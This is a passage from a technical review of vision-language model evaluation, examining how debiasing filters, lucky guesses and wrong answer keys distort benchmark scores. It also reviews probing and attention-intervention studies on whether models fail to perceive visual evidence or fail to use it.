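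| ReVSI | New labels and questions | Cambrian-S-7B | April 2026 | 65.7 | 49.1 |

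## What does the gap between standard and debiased accuracy measure?

Gemini 3 Pro lost 8 points on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro and 46 on the cleaned MicroVQA, but gained 4 on ReVSI. Its reliance on shortcuts alone can't explain such different results. They also depend partly on how often the cues mislead in each test and partly on how researchers chose the questions.

### How often the cue agrees with the answer

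Suppose a test contains one spurious cue, which points to the right answer in a share q of the questions and to a wrong one in the rest. A model's accuracy is then a weighted average of its accuracy in the two cases:

$$A(q) = q\,A_{\text{agree}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{conflict}}$$

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 95% on questions where the cue agrees with the answer and 45% where they conflict. If the cue agrees in 90% of questions, the model scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90% overall. The same model scores 70% if the cue agrees in half of the questions and 45% if it always conflicts. The table adds a second hypothetical model that depends less on the cue.

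| Share of questions where the cue agrees | Model A (95% and 45%) | Model B (88% and 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 70% | 78% |
| 0% | 45% | 68% |

Model A leads only on tests where the cue agrees in more than 77% of the questions. Between a test with share q₁ and one with share q₂, a model's score falls by

$$(q_1 - q_2)\,(A_{\text{agree}} - A_{\text{conflict}})$$

The first bracket depends only on the tests and the second on the model. The same 50-point effect of the cue can lower model A's accuracy by 20 points or by 45, depending on the tests. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies, so that readers can calculate the score for any mix. An average can hide even a very large effect, as it did for the optical illusions in VLMBias.

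Real benchmarks contain many cues, and their designers rarely know how common each one is. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* concludes that reported gains on VSI-Bench can depend on this mix rather than on spatial ability.

Accuracy on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer doesn't measure what a model can see. A model that can usually tell sun from rain will still get every sunny picture with an umbrella wrong if it always answers "rain" when it sees an umbrella. To test whether it can tell sun from rain, a researcher would need pictures that don't show whether there is an umbrella, such as ones cropped to the sky.

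### Lucky guesses

B-Clean deletes every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image, which can lower a score even if the benchmark has no text shortcuts. Suppose it is run with one model on 1,000 four-option questions whose text doesn't hint at the answers. With the images, the model sees the answers to 600 questions and guesses on the other 400, getting 100 of those right, so it scores 70%. Without the images, it guesses on all 1,000 and gets 250 right, made up of 150 of the 600 and 100 of the 400. B-Clean deletes all 250. If the model made the same guesses on the 400 both times, it gets 450 of the remaining 750 questions right, and its score falls to 60%.

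The new score depends on whether the model repeats its earlier guesses. If it does, it misses all 300 remaining questions that it can't answer from the image and scores 450 out of 750, or 60%. If it makes new guesses, it gets 75 of those 300 right and scores 525 out of 750, which is still 70%.

If the model repeats its guesses, its filtered score is the share of questions it can answer from the image. The earlier correction for guessing gives the same result, (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 60%. The score fell ten points because filtering removed lucky guesses, and it removed no shortcut. Filtering also changes the chance level, because a model that couldn't use the images and repeated its guesses would now score zero.

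B-Clean also removes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently on four-option questions, all three would miss only (3/4)³, or about 42%, of them. B-Clean would therefore delete more than half of a test that had no text shortcuts.

#### The 15.4% on MicroVQA

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which seems to be below chance. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) has both four-option and five-option questions and gives 22.0% as the score for random choice. At that rate, guessing would get about 53 of the 240 remaining questions right, while GPT-5.1 got 37. Guessing would score this low less than once in 100 tries.

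Repeated guesses could account for the shortfall. Asadi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in the answers, so a model would repeat some but not all of its guesses. If GPT-5.1 were guessing on all 240 questions, repeating 30% of its guesses would be enough to give 15.4%.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of GPT-5.1's fall from its original 61.5%. If MicroVQA had no text shortcuts and every lucky guess had been repeated, the filter would have lowered the score to (61.5 − 22)/(100 − 22) = 50.6%. The other 35 points need a different explanation. The text may have given away the answers to many of the deleted questions, or the remaining questions may be unusually hard or have wrong answer keys.

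The published counts also indicate how much the deletions depend on which three models were used. If the models used the same text clues and guessed on everything else, their correct blind answers would overlap, and more questions would remain than if each model's correct answers fell on unrelated questions.

| Benchmark | Left if correct blind answers were unrelated | Left if models shared their text clues | Actually left |
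|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | about 220 | about 350 | 240 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | about 350 | about 650 | 514 |
| MMMU-Pro | about 250 | about 490 | 428 |

The models seem to have shared most of their clues on MMMU-Pro. They shared few on MicroVQA, so filtering it with three other models would probably have left a rather different set of questions. When Burgess and colleagues made MicroVQA, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the questions without the images, and a language model rewrote the ones those models got right. This may have removed the clues that most models can use, which could explain why few were shared.

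#### Asking more than once

Benchmark designers can repeat the blind test to avoid deleting as many questions that a model only guessed correctly. *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark of surgical videos, tested each model five times on every question without the video and deleted a question only if some model was right at least three times. With seven options, a model guessing at random each time would get at least three of five tries right on 2.3% of the questions, compared with 14.3% for a single try.

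A model may also choose the same option five times for a bad reason, such as a preference for the first position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, therefore put the options in eight random orders in a study of a text-only Ukrainian examination for judges. Given the options without the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly all eight times on 1,419 of the 11,990 items, where chance would produce fewer than one such item.

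Another approach is to design the test so that guessing rarely works. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) splits some five-option questions into five yes/no questions and gives credit only if the model answers all five correctly. This and similar changes to other tasks lower the average guessing score from 22.5% to 2.9%.

### When the remaining text clues mislead

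Even a filter that ignored lucky guesses would still leave a biased test. Suppose the wording of every question makes one option attractive, and that option is right 60% of the time. A filter that deletes the questions where the attractive option is right keeps only those where it is wrong, so q in the formula falls from 0.6 to zero.

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, found signs of this when they applied B-Clean to two benchmarks of traffic accident videos. They then gave the remaining questions, without the videos, to LLaVA-OneVision-8B. It scored 5.0 points below chance on the 701 questions left in one benchmark and 3.2 points below on the 2,709 left in the other. These differences are too large to be sampling error. LLaVA-OneVision-8B probably favors the same options as the models used for filtering. Repeated lucky guesses can't be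 the cause, because the filter never used this model's guesses.

The same experiment shows how much a score depends on the rule for deleting questions. On VRU-Accident, one of the benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision-8B scored 63.0% with the videos. Both filters are meant to remove text shortcuts, but the score fell to 52.4% after B-Clean and rose to 69.3% after Korkut and colleagues' own filter. Their filter favours questions where adding the video made other models more confident in the right answer, so it tends to keep those that VLMs can answer using the video.

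### Other explanations and their controls

A debiased benchmark usually differs from the standard one in several ways at once, and these differences can lower a score even if shortcuts remain just as useful.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The new images are harder to read | Matched pairs that differ only in the cue, and human scores |
| The answer key is wrong or disputed | Human scores on the questions that remain |
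| An image generator left artefacts | Pairs in which the same generator made both images |
| The questions were chosen because one model failed them | Fresh models that took no part in the selection |
| Any smaller set would have given a different result | Random removal of the same number of questions |
| There are too few questions | Confidence intervals |

Matched pairs are the most informative control because they measure A_agree and A_conflict on the same questions. The pairs in SpuriVerse and CounterCount come close to this, although generated pictures may also differ in small, unintended ways.

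Testing people on a benchmark shows whether its questions can be answered from the evidence provided. *Seeking in Space* (2026), which tests whether models can move through a scene to find the views they need, includes a test in which expert annotators received the right views for 196 questions. They scored 82.5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1 with the same views. If a model scores much lower when it has to find the views itself, unanswerable questions can't be the reason. The cleaned MicroVQA has no such human test. Biologists scored only 50.3% on the full benchmark, which Burgess and colleagues attribute to the biologists' different specialisms, so a low score on the 240 hardest-to-guess questions is difficult to interpret.

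#### Wrong answer keys

Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose that 5% of the questions in a four-option test have the wrong key, and that the filter keeps only questions that three models all fail to match to the key without the image. Each model independently gives the truly correct answer half of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. A correctly keyed question then survives the filter with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, while a wrongly keyed one survives with probability (5/6)³, or 58%. Wrongly keyed questions would make up about 20% of the filtered test, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80%.

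*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a related effect in text benchmarks. It used a version of AFLite, a method from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) that repeatedly deletes the questions whose answers simple classifiers predict most reliably. In the two datasets where several people had labelled each question, filtering with stronger models left more questions on which they disagreed. Some of these questions may be hard but correctly labelled, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong.

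Surgeons reviewed 602 SUREON questions that had passed its automatic filters and approved only 340. The most common reason they gave for rejecting a question was that it was ambiguous or had more than one correct answer. They didn't review the questions the filters had deleted, so filtering may not have caused the high rejection rate. They also applied a demanding standard, and agreed on only 52 of the 74 questions that two of them reviewed. But a benchmark released straight after automatic filtering would have included the questions they rejected.

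#### Selection against one model

Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models in turn. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when it was used as the filter, and none rose.

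The effect was smaller in MicroVQA, whose questions were rewritten using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o lost 41% of its original score, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were not used in the rewriting, each lost 35%. But Pixtral Large, which was also not used, lost slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using two models and checking every question with its original author may have limited the bias.

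Testing fresh models can also show that a filter removed too little. After Ovcharov's filtering, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the options alone, just below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5%. Of eighteen fresh models, fourteen scored within about three points of what guessing and a preference for certain answer positions would produce. The filter therefore worked for most models but failed for some of the most capable ones, whose scores matter most when a new model comes out.

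SUREON's final filtering step raises a similar concern. It lowered the blind accuracy of a Qwen3 model trained on the benchmark's own data from 36.5% to 21.4%, while Gemma-4-31B, from a different family, went from 23.2% to 22.9%. The researchers take Gemma's low score as evidence that the questions are also hard for models other than Qwen. But the step barely changed that score, so whatever Gemma was using to beat the 14.3% expected from guessing is probably still in the benchmark.

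#### Random removal and small samples

Removing questions at random shows whether it matters which questions a filter deletes. Brown and colleagues pruned 100 questions from MMMU, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's vision-blind gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the pruning had no detectable effect. The handwritten filters for VSI-Bench did pass this check. However, random removal doesn't single out the questions a model guessed correctly, so it can't reproduce a fall in accuracy caused by removing lucky guesses.

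Small samples are the easiest problem to check and the one that filtering worsens most. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% has a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 20%, and a score near 50% on 240 questions would have a margin of more than six points either way. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) estimates that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) is one of the studies that report intervals. It tests whether models follow a chart or their factual knowledge when the two disagree, and treats any model whose interval includes zero as having no clear preference.

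### Do debiased scores show true visual ability?

Asadi and colleagues say their cleaned benchmarks "exclusively" evaluate visual understanding. They reason that if a model can get an answer from the text, that answer isn't evidence of visual understanding, so only the other questions should count. But they also warn against treating the scores as absolute, which amounts to a weaker claim than "exclusively" suggests.

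*Adversarial NLI* (2019), a text benchmark, makes a broader case for building tests against models. People wrote examples that fooled a model but that another person would classify correctly, and the researchers hoped the result would challenge even models that didn't exist yet. This is a good argument when people have confirmed the answers, because then bad questions can't explain the model's failures. B-Clean doesn't have people confirm the answers. In removing shortcuts, it also removes evidence that models use the images, because a model that could have guessed an answer may still have found it in the image.

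Bowman and Dahl oppose building benchmarks from examples that current models fail, a method they call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up of those mistakes. A filtered test can also favor a new model that is different from the filtering model but no better, because the filter has deleted many of the questions that only the new model would get wrong. Filtering may also remove all the questions that test a skill the filtering model has mastered. They also consider ordinary benchmarks broken, and would rather see better questions, more reliable labels and larger tests. Phang and colleagues are less critical, and think adversarial tests can work if researchers try them on many models and don't judge their difficulty by the model used to build them.

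On this view, a debiased score describes performance in a deliberately adverse case, and the evidence mostly supports this. The blind scores below chance in Korkut and colleagues' experiment show that a filtered test can penalise a model for its learned associations. In VLMBias, the usual answer to nearly every counting question is wrong. A high score on such a test is impressive. The test can also establish that a failure exists, but not how often it would occur among ordinary pictures, which depends on q.

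Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, go further and defend some of the correlations. They write about language datasets, mainly those used for training, and argue that understanding depends on sensible default assumptions. For example, someone who asks who the president of the United States is, without further context, wants the current one, even though the answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series. They also point out that balancing has no natural stopping point. In the XOR function, the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so the pair predicts the output but neither input alone does. If a designer balances the pairs as well, there is nothing left to learn. Similarly, balancing every visible feature against the weather would make sunlight as useless as umbrellas for predicting it, so someone has to decide which features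 a model should use.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument applies when the evidence is missing, as in a photograph with an umbrella and no sky, although they also suggest that a model should sometimes abstain or ask for more context. It doesn't apply to a model that answers "rain" when the photograph plainly shows sunlight.

Whether relying on context helps in ordinary use depends on the mix of pictures and on which errors matter. If the contextual cue matches the correct answer in 9,000 of 10,000 questions, model A from the first table makes 1,000 mistakes and model B makes 1,400. Model A is the better choice if all mistakes are equally serious. But 550 of its mistakes fall among the 1,000 unusual cases, compared with 320 of model B's, and in medicine or driving those cases may matter most. The mix can also change without warning, as it did for the pneumonia classifier at a third hospital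 system.

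## Does the model fail to see the evidence, or fail to use it?

When a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the error could have arisen in three ways. The image encoder may not have recorded the fifth leg. The encoder may have recorded it, but the connector or the language model lost the information before the model answered. Or the information may have survived to the end, where the language prior outweighed it. Researchers can't tell these apart from the answer alone and have to look inside the model, so nearly all of this work uses open-weight models.

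One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer). For an activation h, a probe for the fifth leg would compute

$$p(\text{five legs} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets w and b, and σ turns the score into a probability. If the probe works on new pictures, h contains the information in an easily readable form. Researchers can also measure attention, the weight that the model gives to each image patch as it produces a word. Or they can intervene, by changing activations or attention weights partway through the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

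| Where the answer goes wrong | What a probe should find | What an intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder drops the detail | Nothing, even at the encoder's output | More attention to the leg doesn't help |
| The connector or language model loses it | The leg at the encoder's output, but not where the model forms its answer | More attention to the leg helps |
| The language prior outweighs it | The leg even where the model forms its answer | Strengthening the signal or weakening the prior helps |

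Each tool can mislead. A probe may detect information that the model never uses, learn a shortcut of its own, or miss information that isn't stored linearly. Low attention to the leg may result from poor perception rather than cause it. Only an intervention tests cause and effect, but a large enough change can damage the model, so researchers compare it with random changes of the same size.

### What the encoder keeps

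*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) makes the best-known argument that the encoder is at fault. It looks for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, encodes very differently (below 0.6). It argues that if two clearly different pictures get nearly the same embedding, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously. A generative VLM built on CLIP would then start with poor information.

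But the similarity score compares two whole-image embeddings, while a generative VLM usually receives separate patch embeddings. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 can also be up to 18 degrees apart, which may be enough for a classifier to separate them. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) trained linear probes on the frozen encoders of two small open VLMs and found that the encoders captured enough information to judge whether two circles overlap, a task the full models often failed.

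In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with full models more broadly, on six tasks. They used existing models that each combine one of four encoders, its weights unchanged, with the language model Vicuña v1.5. Three of the tasks involve matching a marked point in one picture to one of four candidates in another. To get an answer from the encoder alone, they picked the candidate whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point.

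| Task (chance level) | DINOv2 alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | CLIP alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in a scene (25%) | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same part of two objects (25%) | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function (25%) | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
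| Say which object is closer (50%) | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match an art style (50%) | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the odd object out (25% or 33%) | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most of the tasks, the full models do little better with the picture than with a blank one. The encoders have limits too. CLIP is much worse than DINOv2 at matching points, and SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, scores 24.8% at matching parts by function, which is no better than guessing.

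The same readout generally still worked on the activations in the connector and the language model, so the information was mostly still there. Fu and colleagues then separately fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It also weakened the preference for particular answer letters. On the task of matching parts of objects, it reduced the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones (half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each letter appears) from 0.337 to 0.078. Tuning the encoder or connector raised it to about 0.39.

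Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's use of visual information. But the comparison favours the encoder, because the readout is given the right patches and the right operation, while the full model has to find the markers, read their letters and work out what "corresponds" means. A strong language model can also hide weaknesses in the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted the flow of information between image patches in three CLIP-based VLMs, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

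### How many errors happen with the evidence present?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate this share directly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Their probe, VELens, treats each image patch's activation as if the model were about to produce a word from it, and ranks the whole vocabulary. A patch of a yellow car scores well if "yellow" ranks above "red", "blue" and the other colours. The image comes before the question in the model's input, so these activations can't contain anything from the question. Combined with a second probe that checks for the object itself, VELens reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

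It found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, m the share in which the probe finds nothing, and d the chance that it finds nothing when the evidence really is missing. Then m is at least d(1 − μ), which gives

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{d}$$

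The researchers cannot observe d, so they estimate it by adding noise to the object and measuring the share of errors in which the probe then finds nothing. For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the reported bound is 77.5%, which implies a d of about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the probe fails at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does because of noise. This may be false. Many tables are wooden, so the probe might detect "wood" from a patch that records only a table's outline. This association would count as visual evidence, even though the patch records nothing about the table's surface. Colour, material and shape are also fairly coarse properties, and evidence could be missing much more often for finer details, such as a fourteenth stripe on a flag.

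The researchers also increased attention to the object at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, but about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, even though the model supposedly had the evidence.

The distinction between missing and unused evidence isn't always clear. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* finds that particular errors are more common when the internal directions for two concepts overlap. In these cases, the model has recorded something about the object, but in a form that is easy to confuse with another concept.

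### Readable information that the model doesn't use

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a probe can read something the model ignores. In one test, two pictures contain the same four irregular shapes in different positions. One shape in the first picture is labeled, and the model has to find its copy in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 41% right, where chance is 25%. A readout that is given the shapes' locations gets 100%, but it already does nearly as well at the encoder's output, because the copies are identical pixel for pixel. Its score therefore reflects the pictures more than the model, and the same objection applies in part to Fu and colleagues' matching tasks.

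For a fairer comparison, Zhang trained a probe on the activations at the position where the model produces its answer. This probe got 64%. After correcting for the model's preferences among the answer letters, the probe still beat the model's own answers by 21 points, so the result of comparing the shapes had evidently reached that position. The gap was about the same for shapes with ordinary names, so unfamiliar shapes weren't the problem. With these shapes, the model could name the labelled shape and find a named shape in the second picture. Given its accuracy on those two steps, it should have got about 82% of the full questions right, but it got 63%.

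Zhang then edited the activations along the directions that the probe reads. Deleting that part of the signal, or multiplying it by two or four, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than random edits did. But pushing the same layer towards a letter the model hadn't chosen switched up to 3.8% of the answers, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes. So the probe was reading a correct answer that had no detectable effect on the model's output.

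The result was different for photographs. When the task was to match, say, the left legs of two different animals, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8% and the probe at the answer position scored 43.3%, so that position held no extra information that the model was failing to use. A readout from the image patches inside the language model did 16.3 points better than that probe. The gap was 25.9 points for InternVL3.5-8B and 14.3 for Gemma-3-12B. In these tasks, the information is in the patches but is lost before the model answers.

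Zhang traced the loss to a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 heads in layers 1 to 24 connect the second picture to the first. Across the two models tested, redistributing the attention of such heads without changing its total lowered accuracy on the simpler matching tasks by 15 to 32 points. Doing the same to comparable heads lowered it by at most seven points. Training only the selected heads raised accuracy on the animal-leg type of question by 25 to 28 points. The same model can therefore fail at two different points, depending on the task.

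### The usual number of legs

Unlike the matching tasks, CounterCount involves common knowledge that can contradict the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues used it to examine why models give the usual number when the picture shows another. At each layer, they measured attention from the answer position to the image patches showing the counted part. Averaged over the layers, this attention was 35.2% higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

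That could mean that attention produces right answers, or that a large, clear leg attracts attention and is also easy to count. To separate these explanations, the researchers increased the attention themselves. For the chosen patches, they added a constant to the attention score z before the softmax:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \log \alpha$$

This multiplies a patch's weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If the legs receive 5% of a head's attention, an α of 3 raises this to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or 13.6%. The researchers changed the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that best distinguished the counted part from its surroundings, with α set to 2 or 3. In some runs, they also blocked those heads' attention to the rest of the picture.

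Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. All three Qwen3-VL models gained more than five points, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B gained 1.8. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models already have the evidence but underuse it.

The evidence for this is thin. For each model, the study reports the best of 12 settings, which it describes as an upper bound. If each setting had no real benefit and only flipped 10% of the answers between right and wrong, equally in both directions, the best of 12 independent settings would still show an average gain of about 2.2 points on 554 pictures. The real settings overlap, so chance probably contributes less than that, but a gain of 3.3 points is small enough for chance to matter. The intervention also leaves most of the errors uncorrected, and the study includes no probe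 to test whether the activations contain the true number.

Other studies support the same conclusion with different methods. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used probes to find the directions that carry the true count and those that carry the model's answer, and found that the two differ substantially. Strengthening the count direction improved accuracy, while random directions lowered it, so this signal does influence the answer, unlike the one in Zhang's shapes. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the attention in a model's deep layers to find and highlight the relevant regions, which raised accuracy in four model families without training.

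### Ambiguous pictures and the answer "male"

A model's internal signal can also disagree with its output when the picture contains no right answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on more than 800 generated pictures of people in 15 occupations, with their faces and other signs of gender hidden. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When told to guess the gender, each of the four called between 88% and 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

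To see which gender the models associated with each picture, the researchers mapped the activation of every image patch into the model's word-embedding space. They found the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms and scored the balance from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female). Pictures of firefighters scored as male throughout the network. Pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal collapsed towards the final layers, and the usual answer was "male". The researchers never found the reverse, a male signal followed by mostly female answers.

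They then removed a single gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, which lowered the share of nurses the model labeled female from 65% to 30%, and of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the drop for librarians, from 50% to 40%, is a difference of two pictures. For pictures from three occupations, adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while a random direction of the same size barely changed it. Adding the female direction in the late layers had no effect. The middle-layer signal therefore affects the answer, unlike the one in Zhang's shapes.

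The pictures don't show the person's gender, so the model isn't seeing a woman and saying "man". The gender signal is itself an association. Giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the male signal. The late layers seem to replace one stereotype, that florists are women, with another, that an unspecified person is a man. A simple language prior doesn't explain the change, because the female signal grew towards the output when the model received only the name of a female-stereotyped occupation.

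It is less certain where the female signal disappears. The male signal grows in the late layers as the female one shrinks, but a conversion into word embeddings that drifted towards male words in those layers would produce the same pattern. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't directly tested how much their scores depend on the conversion, or located the parts of the network responsible.

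### Mirage Probes

The missing-image tests showed that models often answer confidently with no picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examines whether something similar happens when the picture is there. The paper calls a response mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and non-mirage if, without the image, the model says it can't answer.

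A probe could easily predict these labels from topic and wording, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. For some questions, one version produced a mirage-like response and another did not, even though the picture and the meaning were the same. The researchers trained probes on such pairs and tested them on other responses, half of which were mirage-like, so chance is 50%. The table gives results for probes on the activations passed between layers and for a simple classifier that received only the words of the response.

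| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Words only | Probe on the change caused by the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

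The linear probe beats the words in every row, clearly on VQA-RAD but only slightly in two other rows. Each test set had at most 100 responses, so the small margins mean little. The results in the last column are the hardest to interpret, although they look the most impressive. That probe receives the difference between the activations with and without the image, and its labels come from comparing the responses with and without the image. If one response is a refusal and the other a diagnosis, their activations will differ for that reason alone.

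Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of mirages in the image encoder or the connector. For the paired questions, they couldn't have found any, because both versions use the same picture and the encoder doesn't receive the question.

They suggest that mirages are of two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. To measure how much the text helps, they define the Prior Harnessing Index:

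$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question without its image, and Q_∅ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the index averages 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, an index of 1.20 means the question's text makes the correct answer 3.3 times as probable, and −0.41 means the text makes it about a third less probable. On VQA-RAD, mirage-like responses were more common for questions with a lower index (a correlation of −0.36). The text seems to give the model little help there, so Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the model relies on imagined pictures instead.

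Their other evidence is weaker than it first appears. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that drew mirage-like responses need the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But it judged the same of 99% of the VQA-RAD questions that drew other responses, so the high figure reflects VQA-RAD questions in general. The mirage-like label is also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an X-ray may have used the X-ray to confirm its guess.

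Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction between the two kinds as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by intervention. If it is right, suppressing the false visual content should change the mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD but not the answers a model takes from the text of an MMMU-Pro question.

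## What reduces reliance on shortcuts, and at what cost?

Models often don't use the evidence they have for the right answer, so the easiest remedy would be to prompt them to use it. Yang and colleagues tried two such prompts on SpuriVerse. One asks the model to think step by step before answering. The other warns that the image may contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asks the model to describe them and then answer without using them.

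| Model | Prompt | Anchors | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Ordinary | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
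| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The warning raised every model's score by 14 to 26 points on the anchors and by 15 to 23 on the cue pictures, and no model's score on ordinary questions fell by more than two points. Step-by-step reasoning added five to eight points on the cue pictures, but only GPT-4o improved on the anchors. That improvement is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the anchors are GPT-4o's own past mistakes, so almost any change in its answers will raise its score.

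The warning doesn't mention a particular cue, so it can help with cues nobody has listed. But because the cue in SpuriVerse always points to a wrong option, the warning is also a hint about the answers, and a model could improve just by rejecting its first choice. Scores on ordinary questions stayed stable, which suggests that the models didn't do this on every question. Even with the warning, the best anchor score is only about 11 points above chance, and Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Similar instructions helped even less with counting on VLMBias and CounterCount.

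### Longer reasoning and tools

Vo and colleagues grouped the VLMBias answers of three reasoning models, Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini, by the number of tokens each model used for reasoning. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40% and then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest reasoning more often ended in a wrong number other than the usual one.

These are correlations, because the models themselves determined how long to reason. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions. Counting chess pieces probably takes more reasoning than counting legs, and these models did much better on chess pieces than on animals, so a change in the mix of questions could produce the rise. The fall could come from pictures with objects that are hard to count however long a model reasons. Giving a model the same questions with different token limits would show whether length itself matters.

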